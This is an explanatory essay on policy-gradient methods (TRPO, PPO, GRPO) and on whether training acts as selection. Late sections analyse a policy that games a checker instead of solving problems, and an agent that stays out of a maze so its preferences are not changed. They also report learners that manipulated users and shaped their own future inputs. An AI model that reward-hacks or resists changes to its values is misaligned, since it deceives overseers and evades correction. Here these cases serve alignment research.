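The advantage of an action is the average of rₜ + V_π(sₜ₊₁) − V_π(sₜ), the reward plus the change in value. When these terms are summed over an episode of the new policy, the intermediate values cancel and the value after the end is zero, so the sum is the return minus V_π(s₀). Over the new policy's episodes, the return averages to J(π′), and V_π(s₀) averages to J(π) because both policies have the same start distribution. The expected sum of advantages is therefore J(π′) − J(π). With discounting, V_π(sₜ₊₁) is multiplied by γ and each whole term by γᵗ, and the same cancellation works.

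The proof requires a fixed environment. If the transitions or rewards changed between the two policies, the old values would be values for a different problem and the terms would no longer cancel.

Grouping the advantages by state gives the form that matters for algorithms:

J(π′) = J(π) + Σ_s η_π′(s) Σ_a π′(a | s) A_π(s, a)

where η_π′(s) is again the average number of visits per episode, this time under the new policy. In the two-step chain, let the old policy take action 1 with probability 0.5 in both states and the new one with probability 0.9. The old advantages are ±0.25 in state 1 and ±0.5 in state 2. The new policy collects 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 on average in state 1 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 per visit to state 2, which it reaches 90% of the time. The total is 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.36 = 0.81, or 0.9 squared, as it should be.

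### Keeping the old state visits

The identity is exact but awkward to use, because η_π′ is unknown until someone runs the new policy. Schulman and colleagues replace it with the old policy's visits:

L_π(π′) = J(π) + Σ_s η_π(s) Σ_a π′(a | s) A_π(s, a)

This is the surrogate behind their algorithm, TRPO, and behind its successor PPO. In the chain, write σ₁, σ₂ for the old probabilities of action 1 and σ₁′, σ₂′ for the new ones. Subtracting the two formulas gives

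J − L = (σ₁′ − σ₁)(σ₂′ − σ₂)

The error is the product of the two changes, so it is tiny when both are small. The table starts from an old policy with 0.5 in both states.

| New probabilities | Surrogate L | True J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.55, 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.3025 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

In the last row, the surrogate has gone up but J has gone down. The surrogate weights the reward lost through bad actions in state 2 by one half, because the old policy reached that state half the time, but the new policy reaches it nine times in ten.

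At the old policy, the surrogate matches J in both value and slope in any problem. Changing θ changes the visits η, but in the identity each visit count multiplies Σ_a π′(a | s) A_π(s, a), which is zero when π′ = π because A_π averages to zero over π's own actions. The change in visits therefore contributes nothing to the slope at that point. This is another way to see why the policy gradient theorem contains no ∇η.

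Software estimates L from samples of the old policy by reweighting them:

E_π[ (π′(a | s) / π(a | s)) · A_π(s, a) ]

*GPG* (Mao, Dong and Dou, 2025) derives this expression from the gradient. Computing the exact gradient from an old policy's data requires the ratio of the two policies' state probabilities as well as the ratio of their action probabilities. *GPG* drops the state ratio and uses the old policy's advantages in place of the new policy's. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore calls the result a first-order approximation.

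In the bandit there is only one state, so the policy cannot affect which states are visited, and with exact advantages the surrogate equals J everywhere. The same would hold for a language model if a whole response counted as one action. But the probability ratio of a response is the product of its token ratios, and a thousand ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000. Implementations therefore use a separate ratio for each token. The states are then the partial responses, and the surrogate averages over those that the old model generated.

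### How rebuilt surrogates push up a fixed J

Matching slopes guarantee that a small enough step on L improves J, without saying how small. Schulman and colleagues answer that with a lower bound. Let D be the largest difference between the two policies in any state, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. For discounted returns,

J(π′) ≥ L_π(π′) − C D², with C = 4γA_max / (1 − γ)²

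where A_max is the largest absolute advantage. One of their two proofs couples the policies so that at each step they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − D. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first time the two disagree. Errors need a second disagreement, which is why D appears squared.

Call the right-hand side M. It touches J at the old policy, where D is zero, and lies on or below J everywhere else. If the next policy π₁ maximises M₀, the bound built at π₀, then

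J(π₁) ≥ M₀(π₁) ≥ M₀(π₀) = J(π₀)

The learner then builds M₁ at π₁ and repeats. M changes at every step, but the value of J never decreases. The inequalities from successive steps can be chained together only because J is the same function in each.

In the two-step chain the error formula shows that a penalty of D² is enough. Treating the two probabilities themselves as the parameters and starting at 0.1 in both states, the best step each time is:

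| Old probability in both states | New probability | Surrogate L | Guaranteed J | Actual J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1 |

The general constant allows much smaller steps. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 39,600. The surrogate gain is at most 200D, so the bound cannot guarantee improvement for any step that changes the policy by more than about half a percentage point in some state. Schulman and colleagues say that steps this small are impractical. TRPO departs from the theory by replacing the penalty with a hard limit, limiting the average change over states instead of the largest, and ignoring errors in the estimated advantages. It measures the change by KL divergence, the average log-ratio of old to new action probabilities.

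TRPO worked well on all four simulated control tasks with the same KL limit of 0.01. The natural gradient with a fixed penalty coefficient did well on the two easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forwards. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later supplied some of the missing theory by bounding how much performance a step can lose when the average KL divergence is limited. Work on language models, including *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026), still starts from the 2015 bound.

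### What clipping gives up

TRPO solves a constrained problem at every update, which *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes as highly inefficient at large scale. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) replaced the constraint with a change to the surrogate. PPO clips each probability ratio to an interval around 1, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, and takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. If the bandit learner collects a batch at p = 0.5, its clipped surrogate rises until p = 0.6 and is flat beyond that. The next batch, collected at 0.6, gives a surrogate that becomes completely flat at 0.72, while J has no plateau at either point.

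"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" (2017) calls the clipped objective a pessimistic bound, but it is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, which can exceed J. In the chain, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.41) keeps every ratio inside the clipping interval, so clipping has no effect. Both surrogates rise from 0.25 to 0.255, while J falls from 0.25 to 0.246.

Clipping also doesn't limit how far the policy moves. Every ratio equals 1 on the first step after a new batch, so clipping doesn't affect that step, however large it is. Once a ratio has left the interval in the direction its advantage favours, that sample contributes no gradient. Updates for other samples can still push the ratio further through the shared weights, and the clipped term does not pull it back. PPO therefore lacks the guarantee that J never falls.

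How much this matters depends on how often the learner reuses a batch. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that clipping has no effect with one update per batch, that GRPO originally ran this way, and that developers now often tune their systems to stay on-policy. Gao and colleagues analyzed the case of several updates per batch. If the plain average update is zero at some policy, the first clipped update is also zero because all ratios are 1, so later passes over the batch don't change the policy either. If the plain update is not zero, small enough clipped steps change the policy. The two methods therefore stop at the same policies if the batches have no noise.

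They then simulated a softmax policy over four answers to measure the effect of noise, using batches of 256 samples and 3,000 rounds of training. The table gives the largest shift in the end point across 21 configurations, measured as the sum of the absolute errors in the four probabilities.

| Passes per batch | Largest shift of the end point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.074 |

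The shift is towards policies that concentrate on fewer answers, because later passes over a batch fit the noise in that batch. This shift is small compared with the gap of 0.50 to 1.10 between the end points of GRPO and the corrected estimator. In a separate noise-free version, clipping affected 54% to 100% of samples early in training, but every run still ended at the same point as the plain update. The result is weak evidence about a large network that reuses its batches many times, because a policy with four outputs has no shared weights through which training on one prompt could affect another.

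Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?*, studied TRPO and PPO on simulated robots. At the usual batch sizes, the gradient estimates correlated poorly with gradients computed from many more samples, and the surrogate often did not match the landscape of the true return. The learned value networks also failed to fit the true values. These results don't make J depend on history, but they do mean that a run can improve for reasons the theory above doesn't cover.

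### Why the loss in the code is not J

The GRPO loss, without any penalty terms, is zero on each fresh batch. All ratios are 1, so the loss reduces to the average advantage, and each group's advantages add up to zero by construction. The loss is therefore zero whether the model solves 5% of its prompts or 95%. Thrampoulidis and colleagues use this to show that the PPO-style loss cannot be the function that GRPO maximizes. Averaged over the current policy, that loss is zero for all parameter values, whereas GRPO's updates imply the function 2 arcsin√p, where p is the probability that the model solves the prompt.

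The surrogate's gain depends on both the new parameters θ′ and the old parameters θ. In the bandit it is 0.3σ(θ′) − 0.3σ(θ), which is zero whenever θ′ = θ. The software differentiates with respect to θ′ and holds θ fixed, which gives the slope of J. Varying both together would give a derivative of zero, as in self-play. The surrogate measures improvement over the policy that collected the data, and the improvements from successive steps add up to the change in J.

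The loss can also be flat where J is not. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Less, Learn More* that more than 35% of prompts in their 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter runs gave groups with no usable differences in reward, so all the advantages were zero. The success probability on such a prompt still has a slope, which a larger sample would reveal.

First derivatives are all that ordinary training needs from the loss, and there the frozen batch does no harm. Second derivatives come out wrong. For J = E[R], differentiating twice gives

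∇²J = E[ R ∇²log π + R (∇log π)(∇log π)ᵀ ]

where log π is the log-probability of the whole trajectory. Differentiating the log-probability loss twice gives only the first part. The second part comes from the effect of θ on which data appear, and the frozen batch leaves it out. At θ = −2 in the bandit, the true second derivative is +0.024. The loss without a baseline gives −0.077 and the loss with one gives 0, although a baseline cannot change J. The ratio surrogate is right in the bandit but misses the interaction between the two decisions in the chain, where the mixed second derivative at θ = (0, 0) is 0.0625 for J and 0 for L.

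*DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar et al., 2018) traces errors in higher-order derivatives to losses that treat part of the objective as a fixed sample. It instead multiplies each reward by a factor that always evaluates to 1 but whose derivative is the score of all the actions that influenced the reward. The derivative estimates then stay correct however many times the software differentiates the objective. Methods that differentiate through a learning step, for instance to predict how an opponent will learn, need these higher-order derivatives.

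### Signals that do change during training

PPO usually trains a value network alongside the policy. In the loop that *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes, each batch is used to update both. The value network should predict V_π, which changes with the policy. In the chain, the correct value of state 1 is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 and 0.81 when both are 0.9. The value network's error is a fixed function of both networks' weights, but as a function of the value network's weights alone, it changes as the policy does.

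A value network that lags behind the policy adds only noise to the gradient if it serves just as a baseline. It can also bias the gradient if its predictions replace future rewards, as they do in generalised advantage estimation, the usual method in PPO. Suppose the policy has reached 0.9 in both states, but the value network still rates state 2 at 0.5. The learner then values the move to state 2 at 0.5 instead of 0.9, so the estimated slope for θ₁ is 56% of its true size. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no value network.

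The input data also change, since a better policy visits different states. Robot-control code often rescales inputs by running averages of past inputs, and these averages are part of the policy. If an engineer saves and reloads the weights without the averages, the same weights will produce different actions, and the save-and-reload test will fail even though the environment is fixed. Counting the averages as parameters makes J a fixed function again.

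Most optimisers also store information about past gradients. Adam, the usual choice for neural networks, divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a slower running average of their squares. If a weight's gradient has been close to zero for thousands of steps, perhaps because every sampled answer was wrong, and a steady gradient then appears, the slower average takes time to catch up. With Adam's standard settings, the steps grow to about 6.5 times their normal size before they shrink again. Two runs that reach the same weights with different stored averages can therefore take quite different next steps, even though the expected return at those weights is the same.

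Networks trained on changing targets for long enough can lose the ability to learn. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) studied this in PPO on Atari games and simulated robots. The networks' internal features became less varied, and the networks got worse at fitting new targets. Stronger changes in the training signal made both problems worse, until the policy's performance collapsed regardless of how well the value network performed. Clipping didn't prevent the collapse. If a network represents different states almost identically, an update for one state also changes the policy in the others, and the ratios don't measure that change in states outside the batch.

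If a network in this condition has the same action probabilities in every state as a healthy one, the two have the same expected return, because J depends on the weights only through those probabilities. Further training may still improve the healthy network but not the other.

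## What the fixed function implies for training as selection

When the environment stays fixed, a parameter vector has the same expected return in every run that reaches it. Demski used this property, among others, to distinguish selection from control, so a policy-gradient run should look like selection. His other properties fit policy-gradient training less well, and people who agree that J is fixed still disagree about what training favours.

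### Demski's features, one at a time

*Selection vs Control* treats reinforcement learning as a contrary case because of its dependence on earlier choices, but that dependence lies within an episode. In the two-step chain, moving to state 2 is worth 0.5 to an agent that chooses well there half the time and 0.9 to one that does so 90% of the time. J averages over whole episodes, so each policy's score already includes this effect.

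A selection process can also try any candidate in its space. An engineer could load any weights into the network and run them, but a policy-gradient program runs only its current policy. At θ = 0, it uses rewards and score vectors from that policy to estimate that a slightly larger θ would increase the expected reward. It never runs the policy at θ = −0.1 and rejects it as worse, whereas simulated annealing routinely tries and rejects candidates.

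Demski counts local search as selection but describes it as a controller working inside a search. He says that any clever search algorithm has to behave like a controller, because each evaluation uses computing time that it cannot get back. A policy-gradient run fits that description well, since the scores over parameter space are fixed and the run follows one path through them. The outcome can depend heavily on that path. In the noisy bandit runs, the natural gradient could settle on the worse arm even though the better one had the higher score throughout.

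Policy-gradient training fits the description of selection least well in the feedback it gets. Measuring a success rate of 0.375 with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 9,400 responses, and one training step uses far fewer. Demski argues that as evaluation takes more resources, a search turns into pure control because it can no longer filter candidates by their results. Evaluating a policy accurately takes many responses, but each training batch also gives a rough estimate of the objective's slope in every direction of parameter space at once, which simulated annealing never gets.

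For an engineer training in a simulator, only the final policy matters, but a gambler also cares about the rewards collected during training. In the bandit, exact ascent from θ = −2 to θ = 2 with a step size of 0.1 takes about 750 steps. A gambler who makes one real pull per step collects about 637 on average, against 750 for always pulling arm 1.

### Learning with and without a function to optimise

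Demski approached the same contrast from the learner's side in *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019). He defines credit assignment as the problem of turning feedback into improvements to a strategy made of interacting parts. The reward for an action at time 12 might not arrive until time 32. An offline learner can handle this crudely by fixing one strategy, adding up its rewards, and comparing the total with another strategy's. That total is a function of the strategy, which the learner can optimise. An online learner acts while it learns and cannot replay the same stretch with a different strategy, so in Demski's view it has no such function.

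He is suspicious of "model-free" algorithms, which learn what to do without predicting the consequences. In practice they usually rely on a simulator that can replay the task and on episodes whose rewards are unrelated, and animals have neither. After readers of an earlier version of the essay told him that policy-gradient methods could do without episodes, he added a discussion of them. His example is a company that earns $100,000 in a quarter and doesn't know whether its chief executive deserves the credit. It pays out a fraction of the money as a bonus anyway. Some bad decisions earn bonuses, but over many quarters the errors cancel and good decisions earn more. The learner follows the gradient on average without being able to calculate it, which is a fair account of the log-derivative trick.

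Demski thought the errors cancel only if the learner keeps returning to the same situations, which is the ergodicity condition. He said he was partly guessing, because it was unclear from the derivations he had found which assumptions were essential. He is right about a learner that never resets, such as the robot that can fall into a pit. The problem goes away when episodes restart from a fixed distribution, as a language model's responses do.

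In the comments below the essay, a reader objected that REINFORCE already learns to act directly from reward, without a second component that predicts value. Demski answered that the episodes serve as a model, because they tie every reward to every action in the same episode, and that with infinitely long episodes the learner would never update. The reader then proposed a version without episodes, where each reward triggers an update for all earlier actions, with less weight on older ones. Demski came to see this as a plausible counterexample to his claim, though he still wondered about ergodicity. He reasoned that a punishment the agent could not avoid would wrongly discourage whatever it had just done, but that such errors should average out, and that the decay could be read as how much weight the learner gives to distant rewards.

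He may have conceded too much. An update with decaying weights credits each action with its discounted future reward and omits the outer discount factor. Nota and Thomas showed that this update is not, in general, the gradient of any function. It comes close to the gradient of average reward if the influence of past states fades much faster than the weights decay, a condition that again requires ergodicity.

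In another reply, Demski addressed the reader's point that evolution also has to work out which genes to credit. He disagreed that the cases were alike, because evolution gets a separate result for each genome in every generation. A comparable learner would take several actions at each step and get feedback on each. He regarded that as access to counterfactuals, which normally requires a model of the environment. A program that samples eight answers to 17 × 24 from a language model has this access, because the prompt and the tokens so far are the whole state and the program can restore it any number of times.

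*The Credit Assignment Problem* also has an example in which J isn't fixed but policy gradients still work. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a learner that undoes its recent changes whenever its average reward falls below its lifetime average. Demski defeats it by subtracting the time t from every reward, so that everything seems to keep getting worse. If we do the same to the bandit, the 1,000th pull gives a reward of −999 on arm 1 and −999.3 on arm 2. The average reward at θ = 0 is now different at every pull, so the policy fails the save-and-reload test. But the subtracted amount is the same for both arms, so it acts as a baseline, though a very bad one, and the average update at θ = 0 is still 0.075. Gradient ascent needs only the differences between policies to be fixed, although without a better baseline the noise would swamp them.

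### Parameter vectors as candidates

Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) presents training as selection. Developers use reward to select parameters, he argues, and the model never receives it. He compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog was ever given a biscuit. A trained model therefore need not want reward, or have goals at all, since training may or may not produce them.

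Redwood Research applies the idea to patterns of thinking within a model. Its post lists rival hypotheses about what trained AIs will want, including reward itself, a bundle of context-dependent habits, and some almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each rests on the same justification, that an AI with that motivation would behave in ways training favours. J cannot distinguish between these hypotheses when the action probabilities are the same. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can still lead to very different outcomes in deployment. It also acknowledges that the selection model omits an important factor, how an AI's own reflection affects what it wants.

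Dog breeding is a poor analogy for the algorithm, though. Breeding needs a population, while a policy-gradient run adjusts the weights of one model. In a reply to Ringer's post, a commenter denied that reinforcement learning obviously selects for a model that pursues a goal correlated with reward. The result depends on which models are nearby, and training can't reach such a model if the ones in between earn little reward. With a fixed J, exact ascent in small steps raises J at every step, so it can't pass through lower-scoring models to reach a higher-scoring one. From a given starting point, it may therefore reach one high-scoring model but not another with the same score.

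*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes the best-known case for thinking about the local changes. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He thought many people expected very capable trained agents to be like this. He argues instead that reward "chisels" computations into a network. For example, when a robot is rewarded for putting trash in a can, each reward strengthens whatever led it to recognise trash and pick it up. This process does not by itself create thoughts about the reward button. A later note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

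Turner argues that "we select for X" cannot by itself imply "we get something that optimises X", because evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce animals that pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for everything that accompanies reward in training. If the agent gets a reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He still thinks selection reasoning is useful for generating possible failures, whose mechanisms one can then check.

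Turner's essay originally claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this claim as not true in general, and he now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The score vector fits the corrected wording. It points in whatever direction makes the sampled action more probable, and moving that way may build a computation that played no part in choosing the action.

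Raymond Douglas's *Optimisation* (2026) makes a related distinction. When something is very good at achieving an outcome, predictions of how to achieve it may guide its behaviour, or a process may have selected the behaviour for achieving it. Often both are true to some degree. The policy-gradient algorithm climbs J whichever of these holds for the policy. Several commenters on Turner's essay made the same distinction, and one suggested never speaking of the "agent's" target, since that could mean the algorithm's or the policy's.

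The most substantial objection in those comments is that if one model has a higher J than another, we have a strong reason to expect gradient descent to find it, even if there are subtleties about the landscape. The commenter argued that because real reward signals are imperfect, a model that understands the world and picks whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task. Turner replied that this gives a reason why an event should happen, but not the causal chain by which it does.

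In the bandit formula, suppose a policy that writes whatever the checker accepts gets a reward 2 percentage points more often than one that honestly solves the problem, and a single parameter sets the probability q of the first approach. J then slopes towards the first approach at every q, as the objector says, with slope 0.02q(1 − q). Starting from q = 0.001, exact ascent takes about 50,600 units of training time to reach q = 0.5, compared with about 1,000 to learn the task itself from the same small probability. Starting from q = 0.1, it reaches q = 0.5 in only about 660. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how often the model already behaves this way when training begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse how pretraining changes that starting point.

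### Sampled answers as candidates

Another way to find selection in policy-gradient training is to treat the sampled answers as the candidates. The learner actually tries these, and each gets direct feedback. If the reward depends only on the answer, an answer of 408 earns 1 at both the start and the end of training.

The gradient formula has the right form for this. The average score vector is zero, so the average of reward times score is the same thing as their covariance:

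∇J(θ) = E[R ∇log π_θ] = Cov(R, ∇log π_θ)

In the bandit at p = 0.5, the payouts lie 0.15 above and below their average and the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so their covariance is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the covariance, which is the baseline result again.

Evolutionary biologists have a covariance formula of their own. George Price published it in 1970. If individuals in a population have a trait z and leave w offspring each, the average of the trait changes from one generation to the next by

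Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w δ]/w̄

Here w̄ is the average number of offspring, and δ is the difference between an individual's offspring and the individual itself. The covariance is the part due to selection, and the other term is the part due to imperfect inheritance.

If each of the eight answers to 17 × 24 leaves as many exact copies as its reward, then δ = 0. Three answers are correct, so w̄ = 3/8. If z is 1 for a correct answer, Cov(w, z) is 15/64 and the change is 5/8, which takes the correct share from 3/8 to 1. If z is instead 1 for answers that compute 17 × 20 + 17 × 4, and two correct answers and one wrong one do this, the covariance is 7/64. The share using that method then rises from 3/8 to 2/3, although the checker does not test for the method. This is the same effect as in Turner's red object example. The batch can't show whether the method helped produce correct answers or appeared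 in them by chance.

The natural policy gradient carries out this kind of selection exactly. The quantity by which it divides the plain gradient is called the Fisher information, the average of the squared score. For the bandit this is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The division leaves just Δ, the gap between the payouts. Since p changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p),

dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for populations whose types grow at different rates. The policy's average payout J is (1 − p)Δ less than arm 1's payout, so under this equation arm 1's share grows at a rate equal to its payout minus the average. The shares of two bacterial strains with growth rates of 1 and 0.7 follow the same equation. If the strains start in equal numbers, the faster one outnumbers the slower 20 to 1 after 10 units of time, and a natural-gradient learner that starts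 at θ = 0 has p = 0.95 at that point.

With any number of arms and a softmax policy, each arm's probability follows dπ(a)/dt = π(a)(r(a) − J). Multiplying by any fixed property z(a) of the arms and adding up gives

dE[z]/dt = Cov(r, z)

which is Price's equation in continuous time with perfect inheritance. If z is the payout itself, J rises at a rate equal to the variance of the payouts. In the bandit this is 0.0225 at p = 0.5 and 0.0009 at p = 0.01. The scores never change, but the population does, and selection slows down when almost every pull is the same.

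Plain policy gradients depart from this, because they change θ and the answers follow. After a small step of size α, the log-probability of an answer y changes by about

α E[ R(y′) ∇log π_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y′) ]

where y′ is a sampled answer. Each reward therefore spreads to every answer whose score vector points in a similar direction to that of y′, including answers the model has never produced. Bacteria leave copies of themselves. A correct answer to 17 × 24 may also raise the chance of a correct answer to 18 × 24, or of starting every sum with the same phrase. In the bandit, the extra factor p(1 − p) in the plain gradient comes from the same formula.

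Whether the selection criterion is fixed also depends on what is being selected. A whole trajectory in the chain has a fixed reward, but the value of a single action, such as going on to state 2, depends on the policy. Training therefore changes the values of actions while selecting among them. The same happens to answers when GRPO scores them relative to their group and the reward depends on the other answers.

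### Credit for shaping later training

A policy determines its own training data, so it could in principle affect how later training changes it. The gradient credits an action, through the action values, for the states it leads to within an episode, but not for its effect on later updates. J(θ) is the return of the policy with its parameters held fixed at θ, so ∇J(θ) contains no term for those updates.

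A bandit policy with two parameters, v and w, shows this. It pulls arm 1 with probability σ(vw). At v = 0 it pulls each arm half the time whatever w is, so J = 0.85. The slope of J there is 0.075w with respect to v and zero with respect to w. So w does not affect current performance, but it determines how fast the policy learns. With a step size of 4, one exact gradient update raises J from 0.85 to 0.872 if w = 1 and to 0.931 if w = 2. Plain gradient ascent at v = 0 still does not change w.

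To get one, we have to differentiate through the update. Write θ′ = θ + α∇J(θ) for the parameters after one step. Then

∇_θ J(θ′) = (I + α∇²J(θ)) ∇J(θ′)

where I is the identity matrix. The term with the second derivatives ∇²J measures how a change in θ alters the update itself. At v = 0 and w = 1, the slope of J(θ′) with respect to w is 0.044. For small α, J(θ′) is about J(θ) + α‖∇J(θ)‖², so this objective favours places from which learning is fast. It is a fixed function of θ as well, though a different one, and ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't climb it.

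A policy can persist without credit because training never corrects it. In the discussion below his essay, Turner imagines an agent that has learned to like raspberries, worth a reward of 1, and faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. The agent foresees that the blueberry would change what it likes, so it stays out of the maze, and its expected update towards blueberries is zero. Turner describes the reward landscape as full of such attractors.

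However, J doesn't favour staying out of the maze. With a softmax policy that enters once in a million episodes, the slope still points towards the blueberry, at about 0.0001, and exact gradient ascent would escape in roughly 10,000 units of time. A sampling learner would wait a million episodes on average for its first blueberry. This is a flat region like the others, except that the agent's foresight explains why it is there. Another commenter doubted that foresight would keep the agent out, since an agent able to predict its own updates would presumably also predict the reward of 100 and enter the maze to get it.

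An outer loop can give a learner credit for shaping its own data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner changes the distribution of its own inputs, as a recommender does when its choices change what users like or drive some of them away. They built a small test resembling a prisoner's dilemma against one's future self, where one action gives more reward now but makes the next step worse. The learners were meant to optimize only immediate reward, so a learner with no hidden incentive should take that action.

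The researchers then added meta-learning in the form of population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and occasionally replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones. Some learners began to give up immediate reward to get better inputs later. Q-learning, which learns action values instead of following a policy gradient, also sometimes failed the test. Both methods passed once the researchers kept moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none inherited the consequences of its own actions. In a toy model of content recommendation, strong meta-learners improved their scores partly by changing the users. Because these environments are tiny, the results demonstrate the mechanism but give little evidence of how large the effect would be in a real recommender.

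The bandit with v and w shows how the outer loop can select for influence on training. Two copies at v = 0, one with w = 1 and one with w = 2, have the same J and the same zero slope for w. After one update, their scores are 0.872 and 0.931. Keeping the better copy therefore selects the larger w, even though the gradient did not favour it. The outer loop runs, scores and discards candidates, so this is selection in Demski's full sense. It favours whatever raises the later score, including any influence on training.

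Developers do much the same by hand. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) accepts a narrower form of Turner's claims but, as its title indicates, holds that the people who build the systems pursue reward. Running several random seeds and keeping the best, the remedy that follows from the work of Mei and colleagues, is a small example of selection by developers. The runs they keep need not have followed the gradient better than the others, since some were lucky in the data they generated.
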